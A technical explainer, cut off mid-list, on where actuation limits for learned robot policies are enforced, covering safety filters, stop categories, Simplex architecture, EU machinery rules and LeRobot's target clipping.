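# Where robot actuation limits are enforced: policy wrapper, controller, firmware or hardware

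## The layers between a robot's policy and its motors

An actuation limit restricts how far or how fast a robot's joint may turn, how much torque its motor may apply, or how hard the robot may press on something. Factory robots have had such limits for decades, mainly to guard against mistakes in hand-written programs. Many newer robots are instead controlled by a learned policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to turn camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers cannot inspect such a network and list every command it might give, so they put limits outside it. A limit can be in code around the policy, in the faster program that controls the joints, in software inside the motor drives, or in the motors and gears themselves. Its location affects which faults it survives, how fast it acts and who can change it.

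### From policy to gearbox

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, ran learned policies on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm, with a common division of labour. Fifty times a second (50 Hz) the policy produces a target angle for each joint. Engineers call such a target a setpoint, a value that one layer hands to the next. A controller then runs 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and works out the torque that moves each joint towards its target:

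τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇ + τ_ff

Here q is the measured joint angle and q̇ its speed. The stiffness K_p pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, the damping K_d slows the joint down, and τ_ff is a torque that the program adds before any error appears. The controller runs twenty cycles on each target the policy supplies.

The control program also clamps each torque to the arm's maximum and limits how fast it can change to 990 newton-metres per second (Nm/s). The arm itself enforces a limit of 1,000 Nm/s, according to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*. When selecting policies in simulation, Bronars and colleagues accepted no violations of the position, speed or torque limits, but tolerated a torque-rate violation rate of up to 0.2 because the real arm would cap the torque rate anyway.

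Many systems add a policy wrapper, code that clips or rejects the policy's actions before the controller receives them. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) uses a simple wrapper that applies a damping factor of 0.1 to every rotation a 10 Hz policy commands and caps the total at 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), because large rotation commands can cause errors in the controller. The controller runs on a second computer, so if the policy's computer crashed, the clipping would stop but the controller would still control the joints.

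The motor drive sits below the controller. Its firmware (software stored in the drive, independent of the user's computer) turns a torque command into electric current. Firmware can enforce its own limits and often includes a watchdog, a timer that puts the robot in a defined state when expected messages stop arriving. The motor and gears are the last layer, and they limit torque without software because a small motor with light gearing cannot produce a large torque, whatever the command.

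Some robots also have a safety controller, a fault-checked computer that is separate from this chain and passes no movement commands to the joints. It compares measurements such as joint position and speed with stored limits, and removes motor power when one falls outside them.

The layers run at different rates. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran policies at 30 Hz on pairs of six-joint arms and tracked the policies' targets with 100 Hz joint controllers. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has a 50 Hz policy above a 500 Hz control interface. Policies on arms are often slower. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes two policies for the same Franka model, one with actions at 15 Hz and one at 30 Hz.

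Even these figures make the policy seem more responsive than it is, because many policies predict a batch of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out much of the chunk before new camera images have any effect. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), a humanoid's controller spends 0.4 seconds executing 20 actions at 50 Hz before it requests more, and the policy takes another 91 milliseconds on average to compute each chunk. The achieved rate may also fall short of the intended one. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reports an intended rate of 30 Hz for an SO-101, a low-cost hobby arm, but bench measurements of 18.5 to 19.9 Hz on the same system.

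### What a limit can bound

In practice, engineers limit nine quantities, each to guard against a different harm. The table gives values for the Franka Research 3 where the manufacturer specifies them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Harm that a limit prevents | Franka Research 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Angle of a joint, or place of the hand | A joint hits its end stop; the arm enters space where people stand | ±2.90 rad at the base joint |
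| Speed | Change of position per second | Hard impacts, long stopping distances | 3.0 m/s at the hand |
| Acceleration | Change of speed per second | Overloaded motors, a payload that slips or tips | 9.0 m/s² at the hand |
| Jerk | Change of acceleration per second | Vibration, wear in the gears | 4,500 m/s³ at the hand |
| Torque | Turning force at a joint | Overheating, broken gears, strong pushes | 87 Nm in four joints, 12 Nm in three |
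| Torque rate | Change of torque per second | Shocks to the gears, oscillation | 1,000 Nm/s |
| Contact force | Force between the robot and what it touches | Bruises, crushed fingers, broken parts | Threshold that the user sets |
| Momentum | Mass times velocity | A violent shove in a collision | None listed |
| Power | Mechanical work per second | Sustained energy into a jam or a trapped limb | None listed |

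One kind of limit cannot replace another. A speed cap does not limit force once contact has begun, so an arm that moves very slowly can still crush a hand against a table. A torque cap does not limit speed, because even a modest torque keeps accelerating a free joint until friction or another limit stops the acceleration. Limits also differ in whom or what they protect. In its brochure for the arm, Franka Robotics (2025) says that internal supervision "prevents self-damage", but a bound that keeps gears intact may be far too high for a person's wrist.

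Designers often combine limits on speed, acceleration and jerk in a rate limiter, a function that caps how fast a command may change from one cycle to the next. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, put one between a 10 Hz policy and a 1 kHz controller on a Franka arm. In one dimension their filter computes

jerk = 3ω (a_d − a) + 3ω² (v_d − v) + ω³ (x_d − x)

where x, v and a are the position, speed and acceleration of the filtered command, the subscript d marks the values that the policy's action implies, and ω sets how quickly the filter responds. Every millisecond the program clips the jerk, adds it up into an acceleration and clips that, adds the acceleration up into a speed and clips that too, and only then updates the position. A sudden leap in the policy's target therefore reaches the controller as a smooth, bounded movement. The bound applies to commanded motion, and Johannsmeier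 and Narang offer no worst-case guarantee on force.

### How far a hand travels before a limit acts

A limit acts only when a program next checks it. If a robot's hand moves at speed v, the checks come Δt seconds apart and the arm brakes at a constant rate a, then the hand can travel

distance = v Δt + v² / 2a

after it crosses the limit. At 1 m/s the hand covers 33 mm between steps of a 30 Hz policy, 20 mm at 50 Hz and 1 mm at 1 kHz. Braking at 9 m/s², the largest hand acceleration in the Franka specification, then adds about 56 mm.

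| Where the check runs | Travel between checks | Total with braking | Total if the policy process freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a 30 Hz policy loop | 33 mm | 89 mm | No bound from this check |
| In a 50 Hz policy loop | 20 mm | 76 mm | No bound from this check |
| In a separate 1 kHz controller | 1 mm | 57 mm | 57 mm |

When everything works, the gain from the faster loop is modest because braking takes up most of the distance. But if the policy process freezes, any check inside it stops too, and the arm keeps following the last setpoint it received. If that setpoint was a position, the arm moves there and stays, perhaps pressed against an obstacle; if it was a speed, the hand keeps moving at one metre per second.

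If chunks of actions wait in a queue outside the frozen process, the robot can keep moving until the queue is empty. A hand moving at 1 m/s would travel another 333 mm on ten queued actions at 30 Hz, or 400 mm on twenty at 50 Hz, before braking begins. At the 18.5 to 19.9 Hz that the SO-101 system achieved on the bench, ten actions would last about half a second, and the hand would travel about half a metre.

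The 57 mm in the bottom row also assumes a fault that a 1 kHz speed check can catch, such as a hand exceeding its speed limit. The check would miss a stale command to move at a permitted 1 m/s, because that command breaks no rule until the arm reaches a position limit or hits something. The robot needs a watchdog for this fault. If the watchdog waits 100 milliseconds for a missing message, the hand would travel 100 mm before braking and 156 mm in all.

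Measurements also show the effect of a slow check. Johannsmeier and Narang drove their arm into a hard surface with an instruction to stop once the contact force passed 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. They checked the force at only 10 Hz, the rate of their policy, while the controller beneath ran at 1 kHz. The force peaked at 22.5 newtons with their own controller and at 46.5 with a simpler one. Both runs used the same threshold, so the difference came from the controller. Another variant clips the position error, which caps the pull of the controller's virtual spring. This limited the peak to 28.2 newtons, but in free movement the arm trailed its intended path by about 100 mm on average along one axis.

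### Stop categories and performance levels

Once a limit has triggered a stop, the robot can halt in more than one way. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* gives a use for each on the company's industrial arms:

- **Stop category 0** cuts drive power at once, with no attempt to slow the arm under control. A detected fault can trigger it, since a faulty controller may be unable to brake.
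- **Stop category 1** brakes under control and then cuts power. The red emergency-stop button works this way.
- **Stop category 2** brakes under control and keeps the power on while the robot holds still. A light curtain can trigger it when a person steps through the beam, and the robot can resume afterwards without a restart of its drives.

When a Universal Robots arm exceeds a safety limit, it performs a category 1 or category 0 stop. The company's *Safety Functions Table* defines the safe state as a stop with drive power removed. That definition suits an arm with brakes and a fixed base, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that it does not suit every machine or every moment, because interrupting a physical action halfway through can create a new risk.

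The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions such as stops. Its performance levels run from a, the lowest, to e, and depend partly on how often a function fails dangerously, meaning that it doesn't work when the robot needs it. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Universal Robots gives a figure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function on its arms, or less than one dangerous failure in about 5.6 million hours. Engineers call a limit that has been assessed this way a safety-rated function. Nobody has established the failure rate of a line of Python that clips a policy's output, even if it works for years without a fault.

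The same standard classifies the architecture of a safety function in categories from B to 4. Category 3 requires that no single fault can disable the function, and designers usually meet it with two channels that check each other. For instance, an emergency-stop button can open two separate contacts on two separate circuits. If one contact welds shut, the other still stops the robot, and the mismatch reveals the fault. An older version of Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* warns against confusing these categories with stop categories, which are unrelated. DGUV, the association of German statutory accident insurers, publishes example circuits for all the performance levels, down to individual components.

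Two channels help only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables two protections at once, such as the loss of a power supply that feeds both channels. Robots with learned policies are prone to a software version of this. If a programmer puts an action clip and a time-out in the same process as the policy, both stop working when that process hangs. A wrong setting can also defeat both channels, even when the hardware works. If someone enters a speed limit of 2 m/s where the risk assessment called for 0.25 m/s, both channels will enforce 2 m/s. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that settings other than those the risk assessment found necessary can leave hazards in place.

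A learned program can also serve as the safety function itself, for example a network that detects people and triggers the stop. European law treats this as high-risk. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's machinery regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

### Four questions for every limit

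The same four questions make it possible to compare a hobby servo with a certified industrial arm:

1. Where does the robot compute the limit?
2. Who can change it?
3. What happens when the robot reaches it?
4. Does it still work when the layer above fails?

Layers also differ in how they respond when a command exceeds a limit. A wrapper may reduce the command and let the task continue. A Franka Robotics arm adjusts a trajectory that violates a recommended condition, but aborts the motion if the trajectory violates a necessary one. Xiao and colleagues used grippers that close with a capped torque, so if a grasp is misaligned, the fingers stall against the object. They considered this essential for running eight robot stations unattended.

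The second and fourth questions are easy to confuse because both concern independence. A limit has independence of execution if it runs on hardware or in a process that keeps working when the policy's program crashes. It has independence of configuration if the policy's program cannot change its value. A limit can have either kind of independence without the other.

The Franka arm's own control system triggers a stop when a collision threshold is exceeded, but its programming interface, as documented on a site hosted by the open-source robotics project ROS, includes a function that changes the force and torque thresholds. A policy that outputs only joint angles cannot call this function, but the program around the policy can, so any person or software that writes that program can also change the thresholds.

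In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, AI coding agents rewrote the training code for robot policies and tested the results on real arms without a person approving each step. The agents had first helped build the safety limits, with human feedback, and the researchers then froze those limits behind interfaces that the agents could use but not edit. A policy that broke a limit failed the task and triggered an automatic reset. Freezing the interfaces kept the limits' configuration independent of later changes to the policy. The limits were less independent in execution, because a single workstation at each station ran the policy, the coding agent and the server that relayed the agent's hardware requests.

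Industrial standards have begun to cover access to settings as well as reliability. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers to assess security threats to the robot. According to Universal Robots, if a threat could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must provide ways to prevent unauthorised access to the robot's hardware, software and configuration data.

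## Safety filters in software around a learned policy

A safety filter is a program that checks each command from a policy and, if the command would take the robot past a limit, changes it as little as possible. Simple clipping also bounds commands, but it considers one value at a time, so it will pass a target angle just inside a joint's range even if the joint is moving too fast to stop there. A filter also uses the joint's current speed and a model of the robot, so it can start braking before the joint reaches the limit.

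### The braking bound for one joint

Suppose a joint is d radians from the end of its range and moving towards it at speed v, and the motor can slow it by at most a radians per second squared. The joint needs v²/2a radians to stop. It stays in range only if that distance is no greater than d, which means

v ≤ √(2ad)

With d = 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) and a = 10 rad/s², the joint may move at up to 2 rad/s. At a quarter of that distance, 0.05 rad, the permitted speed halves to 1 rad/s. A filter built on this bound passes any command that keeps the joint below the permitted speed and brakes at full strength otherwise.

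The guarantee holds only if braking starts on time and the motor can deliver the deceleration a. If a joint is moving at 2 rad/s when it should begin to brake and a 1 kHz filter misses one cycle, the joint hits the limit lightly, at 0.2 rad/s. If the filter loses 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40 Hz policy, the joint hits the limit at 1 rad/s. The impact is faster still if the policy's last command accelerates the joint during the delay.

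Overestimating the available deceleration, a, can do more damage than a late cycle. Suppose the motor can produce 40 Nm, the arm's inertia about the joint is 2 kg m², and the arm is swinging downwards. Counteracting gravity takes 20 Nm, and the remaining 20 Nm gives a = 10 rad/s². The arm then picks up a 2 kg object half a metre from the joint, and nobody updates the model. Counteracting gravity now takes almost 30 Nm and the inertia is 2.5 kg m², so the true value of a is about 4.1 rad/s².

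| Fault | Distance needed to stop | Distance past the limit | Speed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 rad | 0 | 0 |
| Braking starts 1 ms late | 0.202 rad | 0.002 rad | 0.2 rad/s |
| Braking starts 25 ms late | 0.25 rad | 0.05 rad | 1.0 rad/s |
| Braking starts 25 ms late while the joint accelerates at 10 rad/s² | 0.31 rad | 0.11 rad | 1.5 rad/s |
| Model omits a 2 kg load | 0.49 rad | 0.29 rad | 1.5 rad/s |

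Designers can allow for a known delay T by requiring vT + v²/2a ≤ d. If the robot moves at constant speed during a 25-millisecond delay, this lowers the permitted speed in the example from 2 to 1.77 rad/s. Designers can also use a lower value for the deceleration a than they expect. Either margin slows the robot even when nothing is wrong. T also has to be the longest delay that can occur, and an ordinary desktop operating system does not guarantee a maximum delay.

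### From one joint to a whole robot

A robot's joints affect one another, and a filter for the whole machine has to satisfy many limits at once. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built such a filter for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. They wrote each limit as a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. The filter lets h shrink, but no faster than in proportion to the margin that remains. For a speed limit, h is v_max − v, and the rule becomes

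acceleration ≤ λ (v_max − v)

where λ sets how abruptly the limit takes hold. With λ = 10 per second, a joint that is 0.5 rad/s below its speed limit may accelerate at up to 5 rad/s². At the limit it may not accelerate at all. The rule for a position limit, with d again the remaining distance, is

acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²) d

where ζ is a damping setting of at least 1.

With ζ = 1, this rule keeps the joint in range if its initial speed is at most λd/2. The permitted speed is therefore proportional to the distance from the limit, whereas the braking bound is proportional to the square root of that distance. At 0.2 rad from the limit, λ = 10 permits 1 rad/s, half of what the braking bound allowed in the example above. Doubling λ to 20 permits the full 2 rad/s, but the rule then requires a deceleration of 20 rad/s² from a motor that can produce only 10. The position rule does not account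 for the motor's strength, which is handled by a separate torque limit, so the two can conflict and leave no command that satisfies both.

In each cycle, the program goes through five steps:

1. It takes the policy's latest target angle for each joint.
2. It converts the targets into torques with the usual spring-and-damper formula.
3. It writes every limit as an inequality on the joint accelerations. The limits cover position, speed, torque and the distance between parts of the robot's own body.
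4. It solves a quadratic program, a small optimization problem that finds the accelerations closest to the policy's request among those that satisfy every inequality.
5. It converts these accelerations back into torques, using a model of the robot and an estimate of outside forces.

Muraccioli and colleagues defined "closest" in two ways, as the smallest change in torque and as the smallest change in acceleration. The acceleration version relies more on the robot model. On a real humanoid, it changed the policy's torques by 12.4 Nm on average, compared with 2.6 Nm for the torque version.

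Outside forces are estimated by comparing the robot's motion with the motion the model predicts. The estimate combines contact, friction and model errors, so it can partly compensate for a load missing from the model, but it lags behind sudden changes. If the remaining error in acceleration never exceeds δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. For example, with δ = 2 rad/s² and λ = 10, the joint could exceed its limit by up to 0.2 rad/s. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the designer's estimate of δ.

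### Tests on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues first put the filter around a publicly available policy for the Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. Other researchers had trained the policy without safety constraints to reach for targets. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1 kHz. As the arm moved between two points 200 mm apart, the filter made no measurable difference to its path, within a margin of 0.5 mm. Muraccioli's team then changed the reference pose that the policy had relied on in training. The arm exceeded a joint limit without the filter, and its hardware protection shut it down, but it stayed within its limits with either version of the filter.

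The Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, was a harder test. Its walking policy had already learned to respect some limits, because violations could end a training episode early. The policy ran at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz. Runs of about a minute on the real robot gave these violations per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
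| Position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version cut the total by 92%, but almost all of that reduction was in torque-limit violations. Speed violations fell by about a quarter with one version and rose by about a quarter with the other. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, both versions eliminated all violations. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that on the real robot the estimate of outside forces lagged when a foot struck the ground. The model was also wrong, because the official description of the H1 differed from the robot's true mass by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and the researchers could only partly correct the error.

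The filter's calculations took about 0.35 milliseconds per cycle on average, less than 15% of the 2.5 milliseconds available. Because this is an average, an occasional cycle could still have run late.

In simulated fast walking with the policy alone, the robot broke a joint limit in 84% of trials and brought parts of its body too close together in the other 16%. The median trial ended after 2.59 seconds. Capping the torque made no difference. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall, after a median of 2.96 or 3.10 seconds depending on the version. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, the robot stayed up about as long as with the filter, so the filter removed the violations but did not improve the walking.

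On uneven simulated ground, the solver sometimes found no acceleration that satisfied every limit. The infeasibility rate was about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. Survival times did not differ significantly between the two fallbacks tested, which were damping all the joints and returning to the policy's own command with only a torque cap. However, the second fallback returns control to the policy just when the limits are hardest to satisfy.

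### Limits on force and torque

Barrier functions are harder to use once a robot touches something. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a hand goes from free movement to contact or from sticking to sliding, so a single barrier function often stops being valid. One alternative is to limit the commanded force directly, with a limit that depends on measured contact.

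Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, did this on a UR3e, a small Universal Robots arm that learned to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. The policy chose movements at 10 Hz. A 500 Hz loop turned them into force commands and limited each one before passing it to the robot's own force controller. In each direction the limit is

F_limit = F_max [α_min + (1 − α_min) e^(−F/θ)]

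where F is the measured contact force, F_max is the limit in free space, α_min is the smallest fraction to which the limit can shrink, and θ sets how quickly it shrinks. Stranghöner and colleagues set F_max to 30 newtons and chose the curve so that force in steady contact settles at 5 newtons. With α_min = 0.15 and θ = 1.27 newtons, for example, the limit would fall from 30 newtons to about 16 when the sensor reads 1 newton, to 7 at a reading of 3, and to 5 at a reading of 5. The curve must not be too steep near that last point, or the force and the limit will keep overshooting each other.

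A fixed limit low enough for gentle contact also weakens the arm in free space, where a strong command does no harm. Stranghöner and colleagues compared their adaptive limit with fixed limits of the kind used in HIL-SERL, an earlier system for training robots with human corrections. People steering the arm to record demonstrations succeeded in 100% of attempts with the adaptive limit, taking 4.5 seconds on average. With the fixed limit, they succeeded in 90% and averaged 5.2 seconds, and the failures were timeouts.

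In 20 collision trials, the researchers commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop. The measured force settled to within 1 newton of the 5-newton target after 0.3 seconds on average. That is quick enough to protect a connector from sustained pressure, but it is about 150 cycles of the force loop. A cap on commanded force also cannot prevent the force from the arm's momentum at impact.

After three hours of training, the SHaRe-RL policy succeeded in all 20 evaluation attempts, averaging 3.5 seconds against 4.5 for a human expert. HIL-SERL's success rate was 65%. The gap can't be attributed to the force limit alone, because SHaRe-RL also divided the task into scripted stages and used learning only for the insertion.

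Torque limits allow a similar kind of correction. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that varied an arm's stiffness and damping during a movement. Clipping a single joint's torque can change the direction in which the hand pushes, and it can invalidate a proof that the motion is stable. Their program, which they call a governor, scales the adjustable part of all the torques together:

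τ = τ₀ + βτ₁

Here τ₁ is the torque from the adjustable stiffness and damping, and τ₀ is all other torque, including what holds the arm up. The governor sets β to the largest value between 0 and 1 that keeps every joint within its torque limit. For a joint with a limit of 43.5 Nm, τ₀ = 20 Nm and τ₁ = 40 Nm, β can be at most about 0.59. Lowering β makes the arm softer, so it follows its path less tightly but keeps moving. If τ₀ alone exceeds a joint's limit, no value of β can bring the torque within that limit.

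Kumar and Prakash tested the governor on a Franka Research 3 with its torque limits halved in software, to 43.5 Nm in four joints and 6 Nm in three. The arm reached a torque limit in three of five movements without the governor and in none with it. The stability proof covers only movement in free space, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as SHaRe-RL's connector insertion.

### What a filter shares with the policy

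A limit close to the policy can take the task into account. The 5-newton limit in SHaRe-RL suits that connector but would be wrong for a stiffer one, and a motor drive has no information about which part the gripper is holding. A filter can also correct a command where a lower layer might only stop the robot. At ten violations per second, the H1 could hardly have walked if each violation had cut its power. Stops also hinder training. Stranghöner and colleagues point out that large contact forces end episodes early and skew the data, so the policy gets less practice when it most needs it. An engineer can also add a new obstacle or a lower speed limit by changing the filter, without retraining the policy.

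All three filters are worth having, but they are not independent, because they run in the user's control program, above the robot's own drives or force controller. Anyone who can edit that program can loosen or remove a limit, and this is more likely to happen by accident because the limits are easy to change at deployment. A filter that runs in the same process as the policy also stops when that process hangs, as a simple clip does.

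The policy and the filter can also depend on the same robot model. Muraccioli and colleagues used the same imperfect model of the H1 to train the policy and to run the filter. If a model leaves out a payload, the policy will command movements suited to a lighter arm and the filter will overestimate how quickly that arm can stop. Shared sensors create the same problem. SHaRe-RL's policy and its force limit both use the wrist force sensor. If that sensor wrongly reads zero during contact, the policy receives no sign of the contact and the limit stays at 30 newtons.

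*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a blind spot of this kind. AI agents operated a simulated gripper through software tools and revised their own instructions after practice. To keep out guesses, a check allowed a new fact into the instructions only if it cited a tool result. But the tools reported only the position of the gripper's tip, and the back of one finger sat 12 mm lower. In six of the seven unsafe episodes, the agent stopped with the tip 12 mm above the table, so the back of the finger barely cleared the table and touched it when the gripper closed. A warning about the finger could not have passed the check, because no tool measured the finger's position.

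### Simplex: handing control to a simpler program

Lui Sha's 2001 paper describes a way to use a complex controller without having to trust it, now called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module watches the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified baseline controller before the advanced one can cause a safety violation. Crenshaw (2008) presents the architecture as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarize Sha's argument that reliability depends on a simple, dependable core that keeps the critical functions going, and that building several different versions of a complex program is no substitute.

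The switching rule must identify the states from which the baseline controller can still recover, and it must switch while the machine is in one of them, allowing for whatever the advanced controller might do before the next check. If the baseline controller for the single joint applies full braking, the recoverable states are those with v ≤ √(2ad), so the joint can move at up to 2 rad/s when it is 0.2 rad from the limit. If the decision module checks every 25 milliseconds and the policy might accelerate the joint at 10 rad/s² between checks, the speed at which the module has to take over at that distance falls to 1.53 rad/s.

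The policy can then be as complicated as its designers like, but Mehmood et al. (2021) note that in the original architecture both the baseline controller and the decision module must be trusted. A mistake in either one can defeat the protection. Their variant, Black-Box Simplex, removes the need to trust the baseline controller. That controller proposes a sequence of commands, and the decision module stores a sequence it has checked as a safe fallback. The protection then depends on the check and on the model of the machine that the check uses.

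Physical damage can also make the recoverable region wrong. A joint with a failing motor brakes less strongly than the calculation assumes, so a switch at the usual boundary comes too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model. A large departure can also trigger the switch.

*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Shahna and Mattila, 2025) applies a similar idea to a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. A neural network controls the wheel speeds in normal conditions. If the robot strays too far from its intended speed, a less precise but more robust controller takes over for the rest of the run. A further layer shuts the robot down if disturbances become too severe for either controller. Because the switch depends on measured tracking error, it can respond to wheel slip that no model predicted,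 but only after the error has grown. Shahna and Mattila describe the result as meeting safety standards only "to some extent".

### The layers beneath Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family of AI models includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, and a reasoning model, which plans tasks and calls on the other models to carry them out. The company does not present any of them as sufficient protection, and its model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (30 July 2026) recommends three layers around the action model. A reasoning model should judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers should handle collision-free motion, balance and force, and the robot should have functional safety mechanisms specific to its hardware.

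The first version of this guidance, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, recommended hardware-specific "safety-critical low-level controllers", which combined control and protection in one item. The 2026 card lists hardware-specific functional safety separately. This is a useful correction because a controller that plans collision-free paths can itself have faults. Both cards leave the robot's builder to supply these layers and choose the limits.

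Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the reasoning model can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. But the terms in its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described the same kind of stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A builder can use the feature to make stops smoother or earlier, but still needs another device to ensure the robot stops.

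### When a filter counts as a safety function

To make a filter a safety-rated function, its designer must define exactly what it prevents and show, with more than a good test record, that it meets the performance level the risk assessment calls for. The assessment covers the whole chain, from the sensors through the computer and its software to the parts that limit or remove motor power. For a filter like that of Muraccioli and colleagues, the designer would need joint sensors whose faults the system can detect, a proven upper bound on the solver's computing time, and protection against unauthorised changes to the limits and the robot model. The designer would also need a safe response, other than returning control to the policy, for cases where the solver finds no answer.

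It is usually easier to leave the filter without a safety rating and put a simpler monitor beneath it. The monitor compares position and speed with fixed limits and stops the robot if either exceeds its limit. The filter enforces slightly tighter limits, so the monitor seldom has to act, but the risk assessment relies on the monitor alone. According to Shahna and Mattila, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes a related arrangement in which monitors detect unsafe behaviour by an AI component and hand over to a conventional controller.

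The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires third-party assessment of learned safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", and of systems with such behaviour that are built into a machine and perform safety functions. A filter made of fixed equations does not need this assessment merely because it surrounds a learned policy. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a network that learns in the factory and never changes afterwards. The Regulation also forbids changes to the limits of a safety function, including during a machine's learning phase, if those changes could create a hazard.

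The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives wanted its AI provisions postponed by at least 24 months, until work on interpreting them was complete. The EU amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the Machinery Regulation's date did not change.

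The Omnibus changed which law sets the duties for AI in machinery. Previously, a learned safety component could have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment removes this overlap by moving machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The European Commission is expected to add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules issued under an existing law. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until specific standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards developed under the AI Act but must still carry out risk assessments based on current technical knowledge.

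## Low-cost learning arms: clipped targets, servo settings and time-outs

The SO-101 is a hobby arm with 3D-printed parts, five joints and a gripper, usually run with LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, six Feetech STS3215 servos drive the arm through 345:1 gears. Each servo combines a motor, gears, an angle sensor and a small control board in one case, so the SO-101 has no separate 1 kHz controller like the Franka arm's. A Python program sends each servo a target angle over a shared cable, and the servo's firmware calculates how hard to drive the motor. Limits can therefore be enforced in the Python program, the firmware or the physical parts, meaning the gears and the power supply.

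### Clipping a target against the measured angle

LeRobot's main software limit is an option called `max_relative_target`. D-Robotics' *Add safety limits on relative action target (#373)*, a copy of the code change that introduced it, shows the first step, which subtracts the joint's present angle p from the goal g that the policy requests. The program then cuts this difference to at most m degrees in either direction and sends the servo

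g_sent = p + clip(g − p, −m, m)

If m is 10, a joint is at 20° and the policy requests 65°, the servo receives 30°. The next cycle starts from the joint's position at that time.

The default value is None, according to Hugging Face's *Robots*, so an SO-101 has no such clip unless the user sets one. An older LeRobot configuration for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, capped every request at 5 degrees by default. Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* advises new users of the company's arms to start with a value of 5 and warns that the movement may be less smooth. Mintlify's *SO-101*, a guide to the LeRobot code, gives examples of 10 degrees for every joint, or separate values from 10 degrees for the shoulder lift to 30 for the wrist roll.

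These values apply to each cycle, so they permit faster motion than they seem to. Five degrees per cycle at 30 Hz permits 150 degrees per second, which moves a hand 300 mm from the joint at almost 0.8 m/s. At 19 Hz, about the rate that researchers measured on an SO-101, the same setting permits 0.5 m/s. A faster computer therefore raises the permitted speed even if the settings stay the same. VideoSDK, whose remote-control software supports the SO-101, warns its users about this effect.

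The clip also limits how hard the arm pushes against an obstacle, because the servo's torque grows with the position error, which cannot exceed m. But a tight clip can make the arm too weak. LeRobot sets the servo's integral gain, which would build up torque over time, to zero, so the servo can hold a steady load only with a steady error. If a load requires an error of 8 degrees and m is 5, the joint can sink, and the clip won't stop it because the program measures each new goal from the lower position. Friction in the gears may stop the sinking.

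Clipping slows the control loop because the program has to read every joint a second time in each cycle, just before it sends the goal. The first reading is input for the policy. LeRobot's developers warn of the slowdown in a source code comment, reproduced in a March 2026 coding session on the sharing site Traces. At the cable's speed of one million bits per second, the request and six replies take less than a millisecond. A lost reply causes a much longer delay, because the library waits at least 50 milliseconds for it, longer than a whole cycle at 30 Hz. The current version allows two retries by default, so three failed attempts could hold up the loop for 150 milliseconds.

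Even when it runs on time, the clip misses several kinds of fault:

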